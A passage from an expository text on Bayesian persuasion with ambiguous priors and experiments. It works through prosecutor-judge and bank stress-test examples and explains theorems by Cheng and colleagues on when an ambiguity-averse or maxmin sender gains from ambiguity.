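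Putting the worst case first can lead to a much lower payoff. A regulator who fears that investors might learn anything about the banks would have to run the fully revealing stress test, since it guarantees −1 and the best ordinary test guarantees only −1.75. If the investors know nothing else, the regulator gets −1 when it could have had 1.25.

The sender may also not know what the receiver wants. In Sapiro-Gheiler (2023), *Persuasion with ambiguous receiver preferences*, the receiver has a private cut-off for taking the sender's preferred action. The sender knows the cut-off's average and bounds but not its distribution, and assumes the worst one.

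Suppose the prosecutor knows that judges' cut-offs lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.4. If every judge had a cut-off of exactly 0.4, she could get a conviction rate of 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent, with an investigation that produces a posterior of either 0 or 0.4. If cut-offs vary, most could lie slightly above 0.4, and those judges would never convict. She can instead design an investigation that proves innocence with probability 1/4 and otherwise leaves a posterior spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. A judge with cut-off t then convicts with probability at least 0.75 × (1 − t/0.8). This bound is linear in t, so its average depends only on the average cut-off, and the prosecutor is sure of a conviction rate of at least 37.5 percent. She can't guarantee more, because the cut-offs might themselves be spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. A posterior of μ would then lead to conviction with probability at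 most μ/0.8, and since posteriors must average 0.3, the conviction rate could not exceed 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent.

Not knowing the cut-offs halves the prosecutor's payoff in this example. It also leads her to reveal evidence in fine gradations, whereas she would use two messages if she knew the cut-off.

### Ambiguous priors and ambiguous experiments together

In the August 2025 note, Cheng considers whether a sender who inherits ambiguity might still want to add more. Both players have maxmin preferences, share a closed and convex set P of priors, and take the worst case over priors and experiments together. The receiver follows the best ex-ante plan and may use lotteries.

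Even the benchmark with a single experiment changes. Let P run from 0.2 to 0.4 in the courtroom, and let an investigation recommend conviction with probability y for a guilty defendant and x for an innocent one. If the even-handed judge follows it, the expected payoff at the prior p is

p y + (1 − p)(1 − x).

With y = 1 and any x above zero, the judge's payoff is lowest at p = 0.2, so the judge obeys only if x is at most 1/4. The prosecutor's worst case is also p = 0.2, where she gets 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.40. She does better with y = 0.6 and x = 0.4. The judge's payoff is then 0.6 at every prior, so every prior counts as a worst case. That includes 0.4, where the probability of guilt after a recommendation to convict is exactly 1/2. The judge therefore obeys, and the prosecutor gets 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44, the most that any single experiment can give her. She deliberately lets 40 percent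 of the guilty go free because this protects the judge against not knowing the prior. In the Bayesian courtroom, doing so never helps her.

Now let the sender use a set Π of experiments. The no-gain proof for a single prior found an experiment π\* in Π to which the receiver's plan is a best reply. With several priors, the imaginary opponent picks a pair, a prior and an experiment, and each pair gives a joint distribution of states and messages:

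p(ω) π(m|ω).

The minimax theorem requires the set of these joint distributions to be convex. P and Π are both convex, but the set of products of their elements need not be.

The problem arises even when the investigation is uninformative. Let Π contain only "always recommend conviction", "always recommend acquittal" and their mixtures. Suppose the opponent pairs the first with the prior 0.4 and the second with the prior 0.2, and tosses a fair coin to choose between the pairs. The judge then faces a joint distribution in which guilt has probability 0.4 after "convict" and 0.2 after "acquit". The recommendation appears informative, since 2/3 of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent receive "convict". No experiment in Π can produce this difference, because each recommends conviction with the same probability for the guilty and the innocent.

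Cheng therefore applies the minimax theorem to the convex hull of the joint distributions. The receiver's plan is still a best reply to some distribution in this hull, but possibly only to a mixture of prior-experiment pairs that no single experiment in Π can produce under any one prior, so the earlier proof no longer works. It still follows that a sender can gain from an ambiguous experiment only if the receiver is willing to obey the whole set of experiments but unwilling to obey any one of them alone.

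### Two states and two actions

Cheng proves that this can't happen with two states and two actions. If all the priors favour the same verdict, a blend can be obedient only if at least one of the pairs in it is obedient, which proves the result in that case. This argument fails when the priors straddle the judge's cut-off, say from 0.4 to 0.6, because the prosecutor can then build a pair of experiments that the judge would obey only together.

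| Experiment | "Convict" if guilty | "Convict" if innocent | Judge's payoff at prior 0.4 | At prior 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.5500 | 0.5750 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.5750 | 0.5500 |
| Even mixture | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

The judge would not obey experiment 1 alone. At its worst prior, 0.4, a defendant it recommends convicting is more likely to be innocent than guilty (0.30 against 0.25). The judge would not obey experiment 2 alone either, because at its worst prior, 0.6, a defendant it recommends acquitting is more likely to be guilty. But the opponent can blend experiment 1 at 0.4 with experiment 2 at 0.6. Against this blend, the recommendations are right 55 percent of the time and no other plan does better, so the judge obeys the pair.

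The theorem still holds because of the even mixture. The mixture gives the judge the same payoff at every prior, so any prior can serve as the worst case, and at a prior of 0.5 the judge is willing to obey. Since Π is convex, it contains the mixture, and so contains an experiment that the judge would obey if it were used alone. The prosecutor's worst-case payoff over Π can't exceed her payoff from the mixture.

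In the general proof, the blend combines one experiment whose worst prior is the lowest with another whose worst prior is the highest. With two states, the receiver's payoff from obeying is linear in the prior. It rises or stays flat as the prior increases for the first experiment, and falls or stays flat for the second, so some mixture of the two makes it constant. At the lowest prior, this mixture gives the receiver at least as much as the experiment that is worst there, and the same is true at the highest prior. With two actions, a higher payoff from obeying at a given prior also means a weaker temptation to disobey. The receiver therefore obeys the mixture at the average of the two priors, as she did the blend.

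Both halves of this argument can fail in larger problems. With three states, a set of priors can have many corners, and one mixture may not balance them all. With three actions, an experiment can give the receiver more and still be more tempting to disobey, as full revelation does in the stress test. Cheng leaves open whether ambiguity can ever help a maxmin sender in these cases, and no proof or example settles the question.

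The theorem also covers only maxmin senders. With one prior, a sender facing a receiver with two actions can't gain from ambiguity even if she is less cautious than the receiver, but with priors from 0.2 to 0.4 she can. Suppose the prosecutor combines her best single investigation (y = 0.6, x = 0.4) with one that recommends convicting every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. The judge would not obey the second investigation alone. But obeying it gives him at least 0.6 at every prior, and when the first investigation is used and the prior is 0.4, no plan earns him more than 0.6. So the judge obeys when the two are combined. The prosecutor's worst case is still 0.44, and her best case rises to 0.7, while no single investigation the judge would obey has a best case above 0.55. An α-maxmin prosecutor therefore gains for any α below 1.

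The earlier result relied on comparing payoffs at one prior, while here the judge compares worst cases that occur at different priors. Always acquitting has a worst-case payoff of 0.6, which occurs when the probability of guilt is 0.4, and the second investigation has the same worst-case payoff when that probability is 0.2.

### A little prior ambiguity with moderate receivers

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues add inherited ambiguity to the model with smooth preferences. The players attach probabilities to several possible priors, just as they do to the experiments. The paper doesn't attempt a full analysis, but two theorems show that its main results don't require a known prior.

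Theorem 9 extends the construction with Pareto-ranked splittings, in which the sender leaves open which of two experiments will run and both players prefer the same one. It asks a lot. The original experiment and the worse half of the splitting must be obedient at every possible prior, and the players must agree on the ranking at every prior. An ambiguity-neutral sender facing a strictly ambiguity-averse receiver can then run the better experiment with probability

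κ = min over p of λφ′(R_L(p)) / [λφ′(R_L(p)) + (1 − λ)φ′(R_H(p))],

where λ is its weight in the original experiment, and R_H(p) and R_L(p) are the receiver's payoffs from the better and the worse experiment at the prior p. Since κ is greater than λ, the sender does better than with the original experiment.

In the stress test, suppose the banks are healthy with probability 0.4 or 0.5, both equally likely, and the investor has φ(x) = ln(x + 5). A test that fully reveals the banks' health with a known probability λ, and otherwise reveals nothing, is obedient at both priors only if λ is at most 0.625. By Theorem 9, a test can then fully reveal their health with an ambiguous probability of 0.656.

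The theorem compares this only with the original experiment, which may not be the best one available. If an investor who is unsure of the prior applies φ to the expected payoff from each combination of prior and test, the test doesn't need to be obedient at 0.4 and at 0.5 separately, and the investor accepts a known probability higher than 0.625.

| Stress test | Probability of full revelation | Regulator's payoff |
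|---|---|---|
| Known odds, obedient at each prior | 0.625 | 1.113 |
| Theorem 9's ambiguous pair | 0.656 | 1.140 |
| Known odds, highest the investor accepts | 0.694 | 1.175 |
| Ambiguous pair, highest the investor accepts | 0.726 | 1.203 |

The pair from Theorem 9 does worse than an ordinary test that the investor would also obey. The last row shows that ambiguity still helps, but the regulator has to choose the odds for this investor instead of making the pair safe at every prior.

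Theorem 10 covers the comparison that Theorem 9 omits. Suppose a neutral sender gains from ambiguity at some known prior p, and some joint distributions of states and recommendations lie strictly inside the obedient set. If the players are instead slightly unsure of the prior, with possible priors close to p that average to it, the sender still gains over every single experiment. Cheng and colleagues add that versions of both theorems hold for senders who are not too ambiguity averse.

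The theorem doesn't specify how close the priors must be, but in the stress test a small spread barely changes the regulator's gain. At a known prior of 1/2, the regulator could raise the probability of full revelation from 0.75 to 0.78. If the prior is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.55, the same calculation gives an increase from 0.7498 to 0.7801. Theorem 9 wouldn't apply to these priors, because at 0.55 an investor who sees the empty test would choose growth over the defensive investment that the test recommends.
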